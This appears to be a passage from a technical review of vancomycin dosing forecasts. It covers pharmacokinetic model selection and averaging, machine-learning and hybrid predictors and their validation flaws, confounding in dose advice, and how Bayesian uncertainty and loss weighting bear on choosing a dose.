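Fat adds to body weight without adding a proportional amount of kidney function or body water, so models that scale with total weight can be inaccurate in people with obesity. In van Os and colleagues' data, the estimated chance of an accurate forecast fell above a body mass index of 30 for the Buelga, Colin, Goti and Thomson models, but held up better for the two models developed in patients with obesity. Wansing and colleagues had only 22 patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. Although the Garreau model fitted well, its a priori error in these patients was 95%.

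Vancomycin levels were also harder to forecast in younger adults. Van Os and colleagues suggest that few young adults take part in the studies used to build the models.

### Choosing by similarity or by local testing

The usual advice is to pick a model built in patients like the one being treated. The Hamburg study supports this. The Okada model forecast best of the 21, and it was the only one developed specifically in people who had received donor stem cells.

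However, the same model also did best in Heus and colleagues' patients, many of whom had no blood disease. The Hughes model, built only from people with a body mass index of at least 40, did best in a general population with a median index of 28. Van Os and colleagues think this may be because it uses fat-free mass instead of total weight, which suits a drug that mostly stays in body water. How a model accounts for body size and kidney function can matter more than which patients it was built from.

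Testing candidate models on local patients is more reliable, though it takes work. Alrahahleh and colleagues found 25 newborn models, judged nine suitable for their hospital and tested those on 69 local babies. Only the De Cock model met their standard, which required a bias within 20% and a 95% confidence interval that included zero. Fewer patients or more scattered errors widen the interval, which makes the second condition easier to meet, so a hospital should look at imprecision as well.

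A hospital can also re-estimate a model's parameters from its own data. Mena and colleagues cite a 2 to 13% reduction in prediction error from doing this in children. Uster notes that it ideally requires data from more than 200 local patients, and that wrongly recorded doses or sampling times can make the updated model worse for all later patients.

### Averaging models by how well they fit

Once a patient's vancomycin level has been measured, software can run several models at once and favour those that fit it best. Uster and colleagues developed two ways to do this. Model selection uses only the best-fitting model for each patient, while model averaging combines the forecasts of all the models, giving more weight to those that fit better.

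Each model gets a score like the sum that MAP estimation minimises, and a lower score is better. The weight of each model is:

weight = e^(−score ÷ 2) ÷ sum of e^(−score ÷ 2) over all models

Suppose three models have scores of 1, 2 and 5 and forecast levels of 14, 17 and 24 mg/L. Their weights are 57%, 35% and 8%, so the worst model hardly affects the averaged forecast of 15.8 mg/L.

In 180 hospital patients, model selection had a bias of −5% and an imprecision of 29%, while model averaging had a bias of 0% and an imprecision of 30%. Both did better than the Goti model, which had performed best in the comparison by Broeker and colleagues. The six candidate models were developed in very different groups, including trauma patients and people with extreme obesity, and removing up to three of them made little difference.

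Witta and Wicha (2026), in *Evaluation of a model averaging algorithm for model-informed precision dosing*, investigated which candidate models make a good set for averaging. They simulated a drug with six models that were identical except for typical clearance, which doubled from each model to the next, from 1 L/h to 32 L/h. They generated 1,000 virtual patients from each model and used a peak and trough after the fourth dose to forecast levels after the sixth.

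Single models had median absolute errors of 11.4% to 25.7% across all 6,000 patients. Averaging all six reduced the error to 9.5%, about as good as a new model fitted to the whole group. Combining only the two extreme models, 1 and 32 L/h, gave almost no bias (0.1%) because one overestimated and the other underestimated. Combining 16 and 32 L/h left a bias of −7.6% because both erred in the same direction. A hospital that combines models should therefore include ones with opposite biases, even if some perform poorly alone.

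The simulation favored averaging because every virtual patient came from one of the candidate models. Even so, averaging did little to improve precision when the models differed only in residual error. Uster reports that in the real patients on continuous infusion, selection and averaging did about as well as the best single model. Averaging protects against a badly chosen model more than it improves on a good one. A single level also gives little basis for favoring one model over another, because almost any model can fit it.

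### Choosing a model before the first level

Weights based on fit can't be used for the first dose. Van Os and colleagues therefore trained a machine-learning program to choose among the six models using age, weight, height, sex, creatinine and three values calculated from them. The program uses XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. For each patient, it estimates the probability that each pharmacokinetic model's forecast will be accurate. Unlike the machine-learning forecasters in the next section, it does not forecast levels itself.

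Software can then pick the model with the highest probability or average the forecasts, weighting each by its model's probability. If three models forecast 12, 15 and 18 mg/L with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the weighted average is (0.6 × 12 + 0.5 × 15 + 0.4 × 18) ÷ 1.5, or 14.6 mg/L.

The researchers trained the program on 70% of the patients, used 15% to compare versions and kept 15% for the final test. They compared it with each single model, with a plain average of all six, and with switching to an obesity model at a body mass index of 40, the default in most hospitals that use the InsightRX Nova software. Both machine-learning approaches were unbiased and had smaller errors and a larger share of accurate forecasts than any of these. Averaging was no better than picking the top model.

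The researchers described some of the gains as modest. The program was weak at telling good forecasts from bad, with an average score of 0.611 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Choosing the best model for each patient with hindsight would have reduced the error much further, but age, weight and creatinine evidently aren't enough to identify that model in advance. The program was better at avoiding bad choices. When the researchers deliberately used the model it ranked lowest for each patient, the results were worse than with any single model used for all patients.

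The study didn't test whether the better forecasts would change doses. Hospitals often round vancomycin doses to the nearest 250 mg, so two models can give different forecasts and still lead to the same prescription. The test patients came from the same pool of hospitals as the training patients, so forecasts could be less accurate at a new hospital. Four of the eight authors are employees and shareholders of InsightRX, whose software supplied the data.

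In Laas and colleagues' study, such gains shrank in new patients. They used 148 treatment episodes in Estonian intensive care to build a decision tree, starting with 20 one-compartment models. The final tree selects one of three models based on kidney function and the day of treatment. In the training data, its mean absolute error was 22.8%, compared with 26.0% for the best single model. In later patients, the figures were 28.4% and 30.2%. When the researchers forecast these later patients' third levels from patient characteristics alone, the tree was less precise than the single model.

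#### A rule-based alternative

In the January 2026 conference abstract *Development and Evaluation of a Vancomycin Pharmacokinetic Model Selection Algorithm*, Hughes, Faldasz and colleagues at InsightRX described a way to select a model without machine learning. They divided 384,876 adults into 129 groups by age, sex, body mass index and creatinine, and chose a model for each group. They used seven of the ten models they considered, leaving out the one-compartment models and the Carreno model, whose estimates had proved unstable. A pharmacist can look up which model applies to a patient and why, which is harder with XGBoost.

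They tested the rules on 144,811 patients treated in the first half of 2024, after the period used to build them, and compared them with two simpler sets of rules. One used the Thomson model and switched to the Hughes model at a body mass index of 40. The other did the same but had a separate model for adults under 35. The new rules were better on every measure, except for bias in predictions made before any levels were available. The abstract includes no comparison with van Os and colleagues' program. All four authors work for InsightRX.

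When two models have a similar amount of bias, the algorithm selects the one that overestimates clearance, which leads to larger doses. This rule is a clinical judgement as well as a statistical one. If a model overestimates clearance by 10%, a dose intended to give an AUC24 of 500 gives 550, while a 10% underestimate would give 450. The rule makes sense if undertreatment is the greater danger, for example in the first days of a severe infection. It is harder to defend for a stable patient, because the risk of kidney injury appears to rise within the target range and PROVIDE found no benefit from higher exposure.

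## Do machine-learning forecasters do better?

In papers from 2025 and 2026, machine-learning forecasters usually had smaller errors than published population models, but they did no better than pharmacists using Bayesian software in the one study that made that comparison. Population models use only a few covariates. Machine-learning forecasters are designed to use more of the hospital record, including urine output, blood pressure, other medicines and dozens of laboratory results, some of which probably reflect changes in clearance that creatinine does not show.

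### What the systems predict

Most of the new systems predict a trough. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025) used records from 546 patients at a Beijing hospital to predict the first steady-state trough (*Machine learning approach for personalized vancomycin steady-state trough concentration prediction*). Their model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the patients. Its five inputs are creatinine clearance, the daily dose, and blood markers of inflammation, heart strain and cholesterol.

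Two systems are meant for intensive care. *Nephrocast-V* (Ghanbari, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the trough two days ahead from 253 features of the patient's record, including the doses given in the meantime. The study used 2,205 hospital stays in San Diego. *DeepTDM* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a network trained on 545 Korean patients to predict a trough at every dose. It also classifies each trough as below 15, 15 to 20, or above 20 mg/L, and a mismatch between the predicted number and the category is a sign to the doctor that the forecast is doubtful.

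In *Development and evaluation of machine learning-based prediction-modelling for initial vancomycin serum concentrations*, Grugel, Westhus and colleagues (2026) predicted the first level in 64 patients with sepsis in Bochum, Germany. All had received a loading dose followed by a continuous infusion. The best model was an elastic net, a linear equation fitted with a penalty on large coefficients, which suits small datasets.

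The OPTIVAN program, from *Optimizing Initial Vancomycin Dosing in Hospitalized Patients Using Machine Learning Approach* (2025), predicts whether a planned starting dose will give an AUC24 between 400 and 600. A doctor enters the dose and eight routine facts about the patient, and the program returns a yes or no rather than a predicted level.

None of these five systems contains an equation for how the body removes the drug. DeepTDM takes a textbook estimate of clearance as an input, but its forecasts don't have to be consistent with that estimate.

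In hybrid systems, machine learning estimates the patient's clearance and volume, and a pharmacokinetic equation uses those estimates to compute the forecast. *A Machine Learning-Based Model for Individualized Prediction of Vancomycin Concentration-Time Curves* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines two learning algorithms with a one-compartment equation for intensive-care patients in Beijing. *Machine Learning-Assisted Prediction of Vancomycin Area Under the Concentration-Time Curve* (Horita, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2026) uses machine learning to correct a population model's estimate of clearance. *Improving Vancomycin Therapeutic Drug Monitoring With a Deep Learning–Based Two-Compartment Predictive Model* (Mao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes PKRNN-2CM, the most elaborate hybrid.

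### How PKRNN-2CM works

PKRNN-2CM is a recurrent neural network, so it processes a patient's record in order and carries a running summary forward. It updates the summary at each event, such as a dose, a laboratory result or the end of a day. Each update uses 48 numbers, of which 40 are values such as the time, the vancomycin dose, any measured level, laboratory results and age. The other eight represent the patient's medicines in a compressed code that the network learns during training.

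From these numbers and its running summary, the network outputs four adjustments, η1 to η4. They play the same role as the patient's deviations in an ordinary population model:

V1 = 33.1 × e^η1

V2 = 48.3 × e^η4

Q = 6.99 × e^η3

CL = 0.0396 × creatinine clearance × e^η2

Volumes are in litres, flows in L/h and creatinine clearance in mL/min. For a patient with a creatinine clearance of 100 mL/min, an η2 of zero gives a vancomycin clearance of 3.96 L/h, and 2,000 mg a day produces an AUC24 of 505. If the network lowers η2 to −0.3 after new laboratory results, clearance drops to 2.93 L/h and the AUC24 rises to 682. The two-compartment equations given earlier convert the four parameters into a concentration curve. Standard MAP estimation fits one set of deviations for the whole treatment, but the network can change them at every event.

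During training, the network adjusts its internal weights to reduce the squared difference between predicted and measured levels. A penalty also applies when the adjustments are far from zero, much like the population term in the MAP sum, and another applies when they change abruptly.

The network does not conserve the amount of drug when it revises V1, the volume of the central compartment. Suppose the level is 15 mg/L and the network raises V1 from 33 to 40 L. The level stays at 15 mg/L, so the computed amount of drug in the compartment rises by 105 mg, from 495 to 600 mg, without a dose. Mao and colleagues found that this worked better than conserving the amount, because the network could correct its earlier errors more smoothly. This is reasonable for forecasting, but the curve no longer accounts exactly for the drug given.

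The two-compartment network was trained and tested on records of 5,483 adults from a Houston health system, excluding patients on dialysis. Its root mean square error was 5.55 mg/L, compared with 5.65 for an earlier one-compartment version and 6.38 for a Bayesian model. The second compartment therefore reduced the error by 0.10 mg/L, too little to affect a dose. The difference was statistically significant (P = 0.01), but the test compared five training runs of each network, so it shows that the gain survives retraining but gives little evidence about other hospitals.

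The gap was much wider in simulations. With a peak level after every dose, the error was 3.04 mg/L for the two-compartment network and 4.50 mg/L for the one-compartment network. However, a trained copy of PKRNN-2CM had generated the simulated levels, which favored the two-compartment design. The one-compartment network had the lower error when the levels came from a one-compartment network instead.

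### Weak rivals and strong ones

The table shows what each system competed against. The errors come from different patients, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| System | Rival | Result for system | Result for rival | Tested at another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKRNN-2CM | One Bayesian model | 5.55 mg/L (root mean square error) | 6.38 mg/L | No |
| Nephrocast-V | Pharmacists with Bayesian software | 3.15 mg/L (mean absolute error) | 3.06 mg/L | No |
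| DeepTDM | Method from a university web page | 6.70 mg/L (root mean square error) | 13.33 mg/L | Yes |
| Elastic net | Best of seven published models | 6.19 mg/L (root mean square error) | 7.83 mg/L | No |
| Random forest | Online calculator | 83% in correct category | 57% | No |
| OPTIVAN | None | 0.720 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | – | Yes |

DeepTDM had the weakest comparison method. Park and colleagues compared it with a population pharmacokinetic method from a University of California, San Francisco website and did not test Bayesian software. In MIMIC-IV, a database of American intensive-care patients, the web method's root mean square error was 31.85 mg/L, which is larger than most troughs. The method was evidently unsuited to those patients, so outperforming it means little. Park and colleagues also describe the fall in error from 13.33 to 6.70 as a 99% increase in accuracy, when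 the error had halved.

The test of PKRNN-2CM was fairer, because the Bayesian model was also updated with each patient's levels. But the test used only one published Bayesian model and left its population values unchanged, while the network was trained on thousands of Houston patients. Accuracy varies so much between population models that a better-suited one, or one re-estimated on the Houston data, might have come closer to the network's accuracy.

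The Bochum study has the same imbalance, because it compared an elastic net trained on local patients with seven published models developed from other patients. The best of the seven was developed from 30 patients with chest infections after heart surgery. Weight was also missing for 14 of the 64 patients, which is a particular problem for pharmacokinetic models that scale with weight. Grugel and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not a methodological benchmark, since machine-learning models generally do better on the patient population they were trained on.

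Nephrocast-V was compared with the strongest comparator, the San Diego pharmacists, who used PrecisePK, chose a population model for each patient and considered how they expected kidney function to change. The pharmacists' error was 0.09 mg/L lower, a difference well within chance. The reference values may have slightly favored the pharmacists, because Ghanbari and colleagues used steady-state troughs that came partly from Bayesian estimation.

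A machine-learning model that forecasts only as well as Bayesian software could still be useful. Ghanbari and colleagues cite an estimate that manual data entry for vancomycin monitoring takes up to 15 minutes per patient, and Nephrocast-V can pull its inputs from the patient's record automatically. But Bayesian software connected to the record would save much of the same time.

Machine learning is most likely to improve on Bayesian software before the first level, when the software has only covariates to work with. Once a well-timed level is available, that level largely determines the clearance estimate, and extra covariates add little. *Machine learning and population pharmacokinetics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared population, Bayesian, machine-learning and hybrid models for predicting AUC24 in patients with sepsis, and also concluded that the choice of model should depend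 on whether levels are available.

### Results in new patients

Hu and colleagues report the most striking advantage, with 83% accuracy for their model against 57% for the online calculator ClinCalc. They call the test external validation, but it was internal, because the 100 validation patients were randomly selected from the study's 546 patients, all at the same hospital.

The way they filled in missing values is a more serious problem. They divided the patients by measured trough into low, appropriate and excessive groups, then replaced each missing value with the average for the patient's group. C-reactive protein, one of the five inputs, was missing for 244 patients (45%). Patients without a result therefore all received one value if they were in the excessive group and another if they were in the low group. A decision tree can learn to identify a patient's group from these values, so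 the inputs contain information about the outcome it is meant to predict.

If the forest did this for all 45% of patients, it would need to be right for only 69% of the others to reach 83% overall. The paper doesn't describe a separate procedure for the validation patients, so the leak probably affected them too. A hospital couldn't fill gaps this way for a new patient, because the trough group is what it wants to predict. So the 83% figure isn't good evidence that the forest beats the calculator.

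DeepTDM was less accurate in external tests. Its root mean square error rose from 6.70 mg/L at the original hospital to 8.99 at another Korean hospital and 9.02 in MIMIC-IV, an American dataset. XGBoost, the decision-tree method from the previous section, did slightly better on the American data, at 8.82, but every model tested on that data did worse than predicting the average level for everyone. After further training on a tenth of the American data, DeepTDM's error fell to 7.84, and it became more accurate than the other models. A hospital adopting such a system will probably need to retrain it on local patients first.

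The one-compartment hybrid from Wang and colleagues performed better, with a mean absolute percentage error of 39.5% in 121 test patients from the original hospital and 35.6% in 2,283 patients from an independent group. It was significantly more accurate than a classic pharmacokinetic model in both groups. This is among the better evidence that machine learning can improve forecasts, but an average error of more than a third is still large. For a patient with a true level of 15 mg/L, an error of that size means a forecast of about 10 or 20 mg/L.

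#### What OPTIVAN's score means

OPTIVAN's developers tested it on 268 patients at a second hospital of the same university, where it scored 0.720. This means that the program correctly ranks 72% of pairs made up of one patient whose dose missed the target and one whose dose hit it. *Optimizing Initial Vancomycin Dosing in Hospitalized Patients Using Machine Learning Approach* treats the score as a share of patients instead of pairs, and concludes that using the program would make on-target exposure more than twice as likely as leaving the dose to doctors.

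More than half of the doses the program approved were off target. Doctors' starting doses were on target in 80 of the 268 patients (30%). The program correctly approved about 55 of those doses, but it also approved about 64 of the 188 that were off target. So about 46% of the doses it approved were on target, compared with 30% of all the starting doses. The program also did worse in women, scoring 0.606 compared with 0.791 in men.

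#### Computed values as the truth

OPTIVAN was trained on AUC24 values calculated by Bayesian software, and Wang and colleagues' hybrid was trained on Bayesian estimates of each patient's parameters. *Machine-learning prediction of pre-dose pharmacokinetics optimizes initial vancomycin dosing*, a study of critically ill children, also trained its algorithms on Bayesian estimates. Its best algorithm predicted clearance within 30% of the reference in 81.8% of cases and volume in 92.1%.

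A Bayesian estimate partly repeats the population model behind it, so an algorithm tested against such estimates can score well by learning that model's assumptions. This may be why volume looked easier to predict than clearance in the children. A trough contains little information about volume, so a Bayesian estimate of volume from troughs stays close to the population model's prediction from covariates such as weight. Comparisons with measured levels, which Wang and colleagues also made, are more convincing.

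Prediction errors can be large even against computed reference values. In Horita and colleagues' 60 test patients, 61.7% of clearance predictions were within 20% of the reference.

### Errors at high and low levels

Average error is a poor measure of how well a method predicts for the patients who most need a different dose. Ghanbari and colleagues compared Nephrocast-V with the pharmacists on whether each trough would be below, within or above the patient's target. Their table covers 81 troughs, and overall accuracy was similar, at 55.6% for Nephrocast-V and 56.7% for the pharmacists. Fifteen of the troughs were above target, of which Nephrocast-V predicted two and the pharmacists predicted none.

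High troughs were uncommon in the training data, which partly explains the network's failure. A pharmacist reviewed ten cases with especially large errors. In three of them, kidney injury had appeared or resolved after treatment began. Three other patients had paralysis, which can make creatinine misleadingly low. Population models also fail in these situations, and giving the network 253 features did not fix the problem.

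DeepTDM also had larger errors outside the range of 10 to 20 mg/L, and Park and colleagues say that it tends to predict levels that are too low. For a patient who is accumulating the drug, predicting too low is more dangerous than predicting too high.

The Bochum results are more encouraging. Grugel and colleagues counted levels above 25 mg/L as high. The seven published models correctly classified between 13% and 65% of these, while the random forest and XGBoost correctly classified about 75%. The elastic net was at least 64% accurate in each of the low, target and high groups. It classified about 10% of low levels as high, which could lead a doctor to cut a dose that was already too small. But the counts in the paper imply that only ten patients had low levels, so this 10% is about one patient.

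OPTIVAN can't distinguish doses that are too low from doses that are too high, because its developers merged them into one category. It outputs "no" whether the expected AUC24 is 250 or 900. The app does list other daily doses that it predicts would be on target. These can indicate to the doctor whether to raise or lower the dose, but they come from the same classifier.

### Learning the wrong effect of a dose

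To recommend a dose, software must predict what would happen to the same patient on different doses. Hospital records are a poor guide to this because doctors give smaller doses to patients whose kidneys are failing.

Suppose a hospital has two kinds of patient. Those with a clearance of 4 L/h receive 2,000 mg a day and have an AUC24 of 500. Those with a clearance of 2 L/h receive 1,200 mg a day, because their doctors noticed they were passing little urine, and have an AUC24 of 600. A model trained on these records without data on urine output could learn that cutting the daily dose by 800 mg raises AUC24 by 100. But cutting the second group's dose by 800 mg, to 400 mg a day, would lower their AUC24 from 600 to 200.

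This is confounding, because kidney function affects both the dose and the exposure. The confounded model can still forecast well in past patients, since a small dose is a sign of weak kidneys in that hospital. Its forecasts go wrong when someone uses it to choose doses, because the dose then no longer reflects the doctor's judgement. A low error on old records therefore doesn't show that a model's dosing advice is safe.

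Some records, such as the Beijing data, reveal little about the effect of a dose. Median troughs in the low, appropriate and excessive groups were 7, 15 and 28 mg/L, but the median daily dose was 2,000 mg in all three. If anything, patients with excessive troughs received slightly less than those with low ones. Hu and colleagues suggest considering lower doses for patients with high BNP, the marker of heart strain, or low cholesterol. BNP could be useful here even if it only marks patients who clear the drug slowly and doesn't itself slow clearance. But a forest trained on these records has little basis for estimating how much smaller the dose should be.

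#### A linear equation without pharmacokinetics

In the elastic net's published coefficients, each gram of vancomycin adds 5.7 mg/L to the predicted level, whatever the patient's size or kidney function. The average patient had received 1.9 g and had a level of 24.1 mg/L. If that patient had received no vancomycin and everything else were the same, the model would still predict a level of about 13 mg/L.

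Suppose a doctor wants to lower that average patient's level to 20 mg/L. Under the equation, this takes 0.71 g less drug, a cut of 37%. But a patient's level is proportional to the dose, so a 17% cut would be enough. The larger cut would lower the level to about 15 mg/L, below the range of 16.7 to 25 mg/L that matches the AUC24 target under continuous infusion.

Confounding may explain part of this, but the elastic net also shrinks its coefficients by design, and 64 patients on fairly similar doses provide little information about other doses. Grugel and colleagues present the model mainly as an early warning of likely under- or overdosing, which is a sensible use. They also suggest that doctors could in principle use the coefficients to estimate the effect of specific interventions, but doing this for the dose would be unsafe.

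#### Testing dose advice on old records

Ghanbari and colleagues also had Nephrocast-V recommend doses. The program tried dose changes in steps of 250 mg, up to 1,500 mg, and picked the dose whose predicted trough best fitted the patient's target. Patients whose actual dose was close to the recommendation had troughs nearer the target, on average, than patients whose dose was further from the recommendation.

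We would expect this if the advice were good, but it could also happen if the advice were useless. In a stable patient with normal kidney function, the pharmacist and the program tend to agree, and the trough tends to be on target. In an unstable patient, they are more likely to disagree, and the trough may miss the target with either dose. When the two doses differed by more than 1,000 mg, larger differences no longer went with worse troughs. Ghanbari and colleagues suspect that these cases involved complications that the model doesn't capture.

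#### What built-in equations fix

A hybrid system rules out the worst of these errors by using a pharmacokinetic equation. It calculates steady-state AUC24 as the daily dose divided by clearance, so predicted exposure is zero when no drug is given, and halving the dose halves it as long as the estimated clearance stays the same.

In PKRNN-2CM, the clearance estimate may change with the dose, because the vancomycin dose is also one of the network's inputs. Suppose a patient has a clearance of 4 L/h and a pharmacist wants to know the effect of halving a daily dose of 2,000 mg. The correct AUC24 is 250. If the network has learned that patients on 1,000 mg usually have poor kidney function, it might lower its clearance estimate to 3 L/h and predict 333. Software could avoid this by fixing the clearance estimate before testing other doses. Ordinary population models are less prone to this problem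 because they don't normally use the dose to predict clearance.

Equations also can't make up for information missing from the record. If a patient's kidneys have begun to fail but creatinine hasn't risen yet, a hybrid model will overestimate clearance, just as a population model would. Doctors also order extra levels when they are worried about a patient, so any model a hospital fits to its records will draw on more levels from these patients than from others.

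Researchers could check a model's estimate of the effect of dose by looking at patients whose dose changed for a reason unrelated to their kidneys, such as a change in the hospital's standard starting dose. Randomly assigning doses would be even better, but the studies described here did neither.

### The quality of the studies

The systematic review *Machine learning models for vancomycin dose estimation in hospitalized adults and adolescents* found 12 retrospective studies, in which machine learning consistently had smaller errors than conventional population or Bayesian tools. The risk of bias varied when assessed with PROBAST, a checklist for prediction research. The review raised concerns about patient selection, the reporting of calibration (how well predictions match observed values across the range), and whether the results would apply elsewhere. Several studies included external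 validation, but none measured clinical outcomes.

Machine learning's consistent advantage means less if the reviewed studies compared it with methods as weak as some of those described above. The reviewers want prospective studies at several hospitals, with AUC24 as the target, before machine learning is used routinely.

Park and colleagues are running a trial of DeepTDM with the approval of South Korea's drug regulator. The trial has a single group of intensive-care patients and will compare DeepTDM's forecasts with those of a conventional pharmacokinetic method on the same records. This will measure accuracy, but it can't show whether patients do better when doctors follow the program. DeepTDM recommends only doses that it predicts will give a trough of 15 to 20 mg/L, the target that the US guideline dropped in 2020.

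## How certain must a forecast be before it sets a dose?

A forecast gives the exposure a dose is likely to produce. To recommend a dose, software also needs a target exposure, a list of doses that staff can give, and a judgement about whether too much or too little drug is worse.

The patient in the earlier worked example, whose trough was 18 mg/L, has a MAP clearance of 3.27 L/h. Reaching an AUC24 of 500 would take 1,635 mg a day. If each dose must be a multiple of 250 mg, the obvious choices are 750 mg or 1,000 mg every 12 hours, which give forecast AUC24s of 459 and 612. How much better 750 mg is depends on how far the true clearance could be from 3.27 L/h.

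### What the MAP estimate leaves out

Woodward (2026) points out in *Uncertainty undermines the validity of antimicrobial pharmacodynamics* that a MAP estimate doesn't show how much better the data support it than other values. Two patients can have the same MAP clearance, one after four consistent blood levels and the other before any have been measured, and a program that uses only the MAP estimate would recommend the same dose for both.

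The posterior distribution provides the missing information: how probable each possible clearance is once the level is known. The simplest approximation is a bell curve centred on the MAP estimate. The weights worked out earlier, 88 for the level and 11 for the population, add up to about 100, so the curve's standard deviation is about 1 ÷ √100, or 10% on the log scale. The 95% interval for clearance is therefore 3.27 × e^(±1.96 × 0.10), or 2.7 to 4.0 L/h. On 2,000 mg a day, the AUC24 is probably between 503 and 745.

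The bell curve works well here because clearance is close to log-normal. *Bayesian data assimilation to support informed decision-making in individualised chemotherapy* (Maier, Hartung and colleagues, 2019) shows a case where it fails, using simulations of how chemotherapy affects neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria. One parameter had a skewed distribution, so the bell curve included impossible negative values and understated the patient's risk of a severe fall in neutrophils.

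Sampling methods don't assume a shape for the distribution of the patient's parameters. Leven, Coste and Mané (2022), in *Free and Open-Source Posologyr Software for Bayesian Dose Individualization*, describe two of them. In importance resampling, the program draws many parameter sets from the population (a million in their tests), weights each by how well it predicts the measured levels, and redraws 10,000 in proportion to those weights. In Markov chain Monte Carlo, the program proposes moves from one parameter set to another and accepts or rejects each so that it visits probable sets more often. Both methods produce thousands of plausible parameter sets for the patient, and the program can count how many predict that a given dose would reach the target.

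Leven and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most dosing software relied on MAP estimation alone. Scherf-Clavel describes one exception, VancoSim, a free program that samples the posterior and displays prediction intervals.

Guo and colleagues doubt that a full posterior would help much in intensive care, because routine data are so noisy and the method is hard to explain to clinicians. Noise seems a better reason to show a wide interval than to hide it. They are probably right that the central estimate would hardly change, at least for a patient like this one. The most probable AUC24 is 606, and the value calculated from the most probable clearance is 612. The difference can be larger with other drugs. *Comparisons Between Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Maximum A Posteriori* (Pananos and Lizotte, 2020) found in simulations of the blood thinner apixaban that the choice between MAP and full sampling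 could greatly affect dose selection.

### From a range of exposures to a dose

Before any blood level was measured, 1,000 mg every 12 hours had a forecast AUC24 of 500, the middle of the target range, but there was only about a 50% chance that the actual AUC24 would fall within that range. The table shows the forecasts updated with the measured level and adds a third option.

| Dose | Forecast AUC24 (95% interval) | Below 400 | 400 to 600 | Above 600 |
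|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 mg every 12 hours | 459 (377–558) | 9% | 91% | Under 1% |
| 1,750 mg every 24 hours | 535 (440–651) | Under 1% | 87% | 13% |
| 1,000 mg every 12 hours | 612 (503–745) | Under 1% | 42% | 58% |

One rule is to pick the dose most likely to reach the target range. Here, that dose is 750 mg every 12 hours. *From Personalized to Precision Medicine in Oncology* applies this rule to the cancer drug imatinib, comparing 14 regimens that doctors could realistically prescribe.

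That rule treats underdosing and overdosing as equally bad. Wakefield (1996), in *Bayesian individualization via sampling-based methods*, sets out a more general approach, which assigns a loss to each outcome, averages the loss over the posterior samples and picks the dose with the lowest average. If an AUC24 above 600 has a loss of 1 and one below 400 has a loss of w, then:

expected loss = w × chance of being below 400 + chance of being above 600

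With w = 1, the expected losses are 0.09 for 750 mg every 12 hours, 0.13 for 1,750 mg once a day and 0.58 for 1,000 mg every 12 hours. With w = 2, the loss for 750 mg rises to 0.17 and the other two stay the same, so 1,750 mg once a day becomes the best choice. The best choice changes when underdosing counts as about one and a half times as bad as overdosing. If the ward gives only 12-hourly doses, underdosing has to count as nearly seven times as bad before 1,000 mg is better than 750 mg.

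A doctor might accept a w of 2 or more when treating septic shock on the first day, but prefer a w below 1 for a stable patient with weak kidneys. Software that recommends a single dose applies one weighting to everyone, usually without displaying it. Getting clinicians to state a weighting is difficult, and *Reinforcement learning and Bayesian data assimilation for model-informed precision dosing in oncology* (2020) notes that they usually work with therapeutic ranges. A loss based on a range is also crude, because it penalizes an AUC24 of 601 as much as one of 900.

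In the chemotherapy simulation, the weighting changed which dose was preferable. If only the most severe grade of neutrophil loss counted as toxic, a 15% dose reduction had a 96% chance of being safe and effective. If the next most severe grade also counted, a 30% reduction was preferable, with a 74% chance of being safe and effective. The MAP forecasts predicted the same grade for the standard dose and a 10% higher dose, so they gave no basis for choosing between the two.

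In Posologyr, the user can instead set the share of plausible profiles that must reach the target. For the vancomycin patient, a 90% chance of an AUC24 of at least 400 takes about 1,490 mg a day. Before the blood level was measured, the forecast was less certain, and the same assurance would have taken about 2,350 mg a day, with a 47% chance of an AUC24 above 600.

### What the 91% leaves out

The 10% spread assumes that the volume is known, the residual error is 15%, the patient's clearance stays the same and the population model is right. The next table shows the spread when the first three assumptions are relaxed, one at a time and then together.

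| Assumptions | Spread in clearance | Chance that 750 mg every 12 hours is on target |
|---|---|---|
| As in the worked example | 10% | 91% |
| Volume also uncertain, by 30% | 13% | 82% |
| Clearance may change by 10% before the next level | 14% | 80% |
| Residual error of 26% instead of 15% | 16% | 71% |
| All three changes | 20% | 63% |

Residual error makes the largest difference, and laboratory inaccuracy may be only a small part of it. In *Population Pharmacokinetics of Vancomycin in Thai Patients*, the residual error was 26% of the average level, and the assay contributed less than 5%. Kalliainen and colleagues tried a residual error of 15%, based on typical assay precision, to improve their model's fit in children. A smaller residual error makes the estimate follow the measured level more closely, but the interval calculated from it will be too narrow if the other sources of error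 remain.

Some programs do allow for change over time. *Population pharmacokinetic modeling of tacrolimus using real-world data for precision dosing*, a study of tacrolimus in young children after liver transplants, calculates prediction intervals from the posterior spread, the residual error and a separate term for variation between occasions.

An interval from one population model can't account for the risk that the model itself is wrong, and the two models that Ekkelboom and colleagues compared often differed by more than 20%. In its training slides, the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC, 2023) advises pharmacists who are unsure which model to choose for the first dose to check several. Disagreement between the models is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because they may share a mistake.

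*Beyond Point Estimation in the Individual Pharmacokinetics of Antimicrobials* reports a more pessimistic result. In vancomycin simulations with full posteriors, every strategy with few samples left too much uncertainty for practical use and was only modestly better than the population forecast. The results depended heavily on the residual error and the spread between patients, which is consistent with the table. But "too uncertain" overstates the problem for the patient here. Even with a 20% spread, the blood level has removed about a third of the original uncertainty and shown that the current dose is probably too high.

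### Are the stated chances right?

A forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. If a program calculates a 90% chance of being on target for each of many doses, about 90% of those doses should be on target. Likewise, its 95% intervals should contain the true value about 95% of the time. Calibration is separate from accuracy because even a rough forecast is calibrated if its interval is wide enough to reflect its likely error. A very narrow interval can make a fairly accurate forecast poorly calibrated.

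Nobody can measure AUC24 directly, so hospitals would have to test calibration on measured levels, which vary more than true levels. The worked patient's forecast trough on 750 mg every 12 hours is 13.0 mg/L. The 95% interval for the true trough, which Maier and colleagues call a credible interval, is 9.8 to 17.1 mg/L. Their prediction interval adds the residual error, which widens the range for this patient to 8.7 to 19.5 mg/L. A measured trough of 19 mg/L would therefore be unusual but wouldn't prove the forecast wrong.

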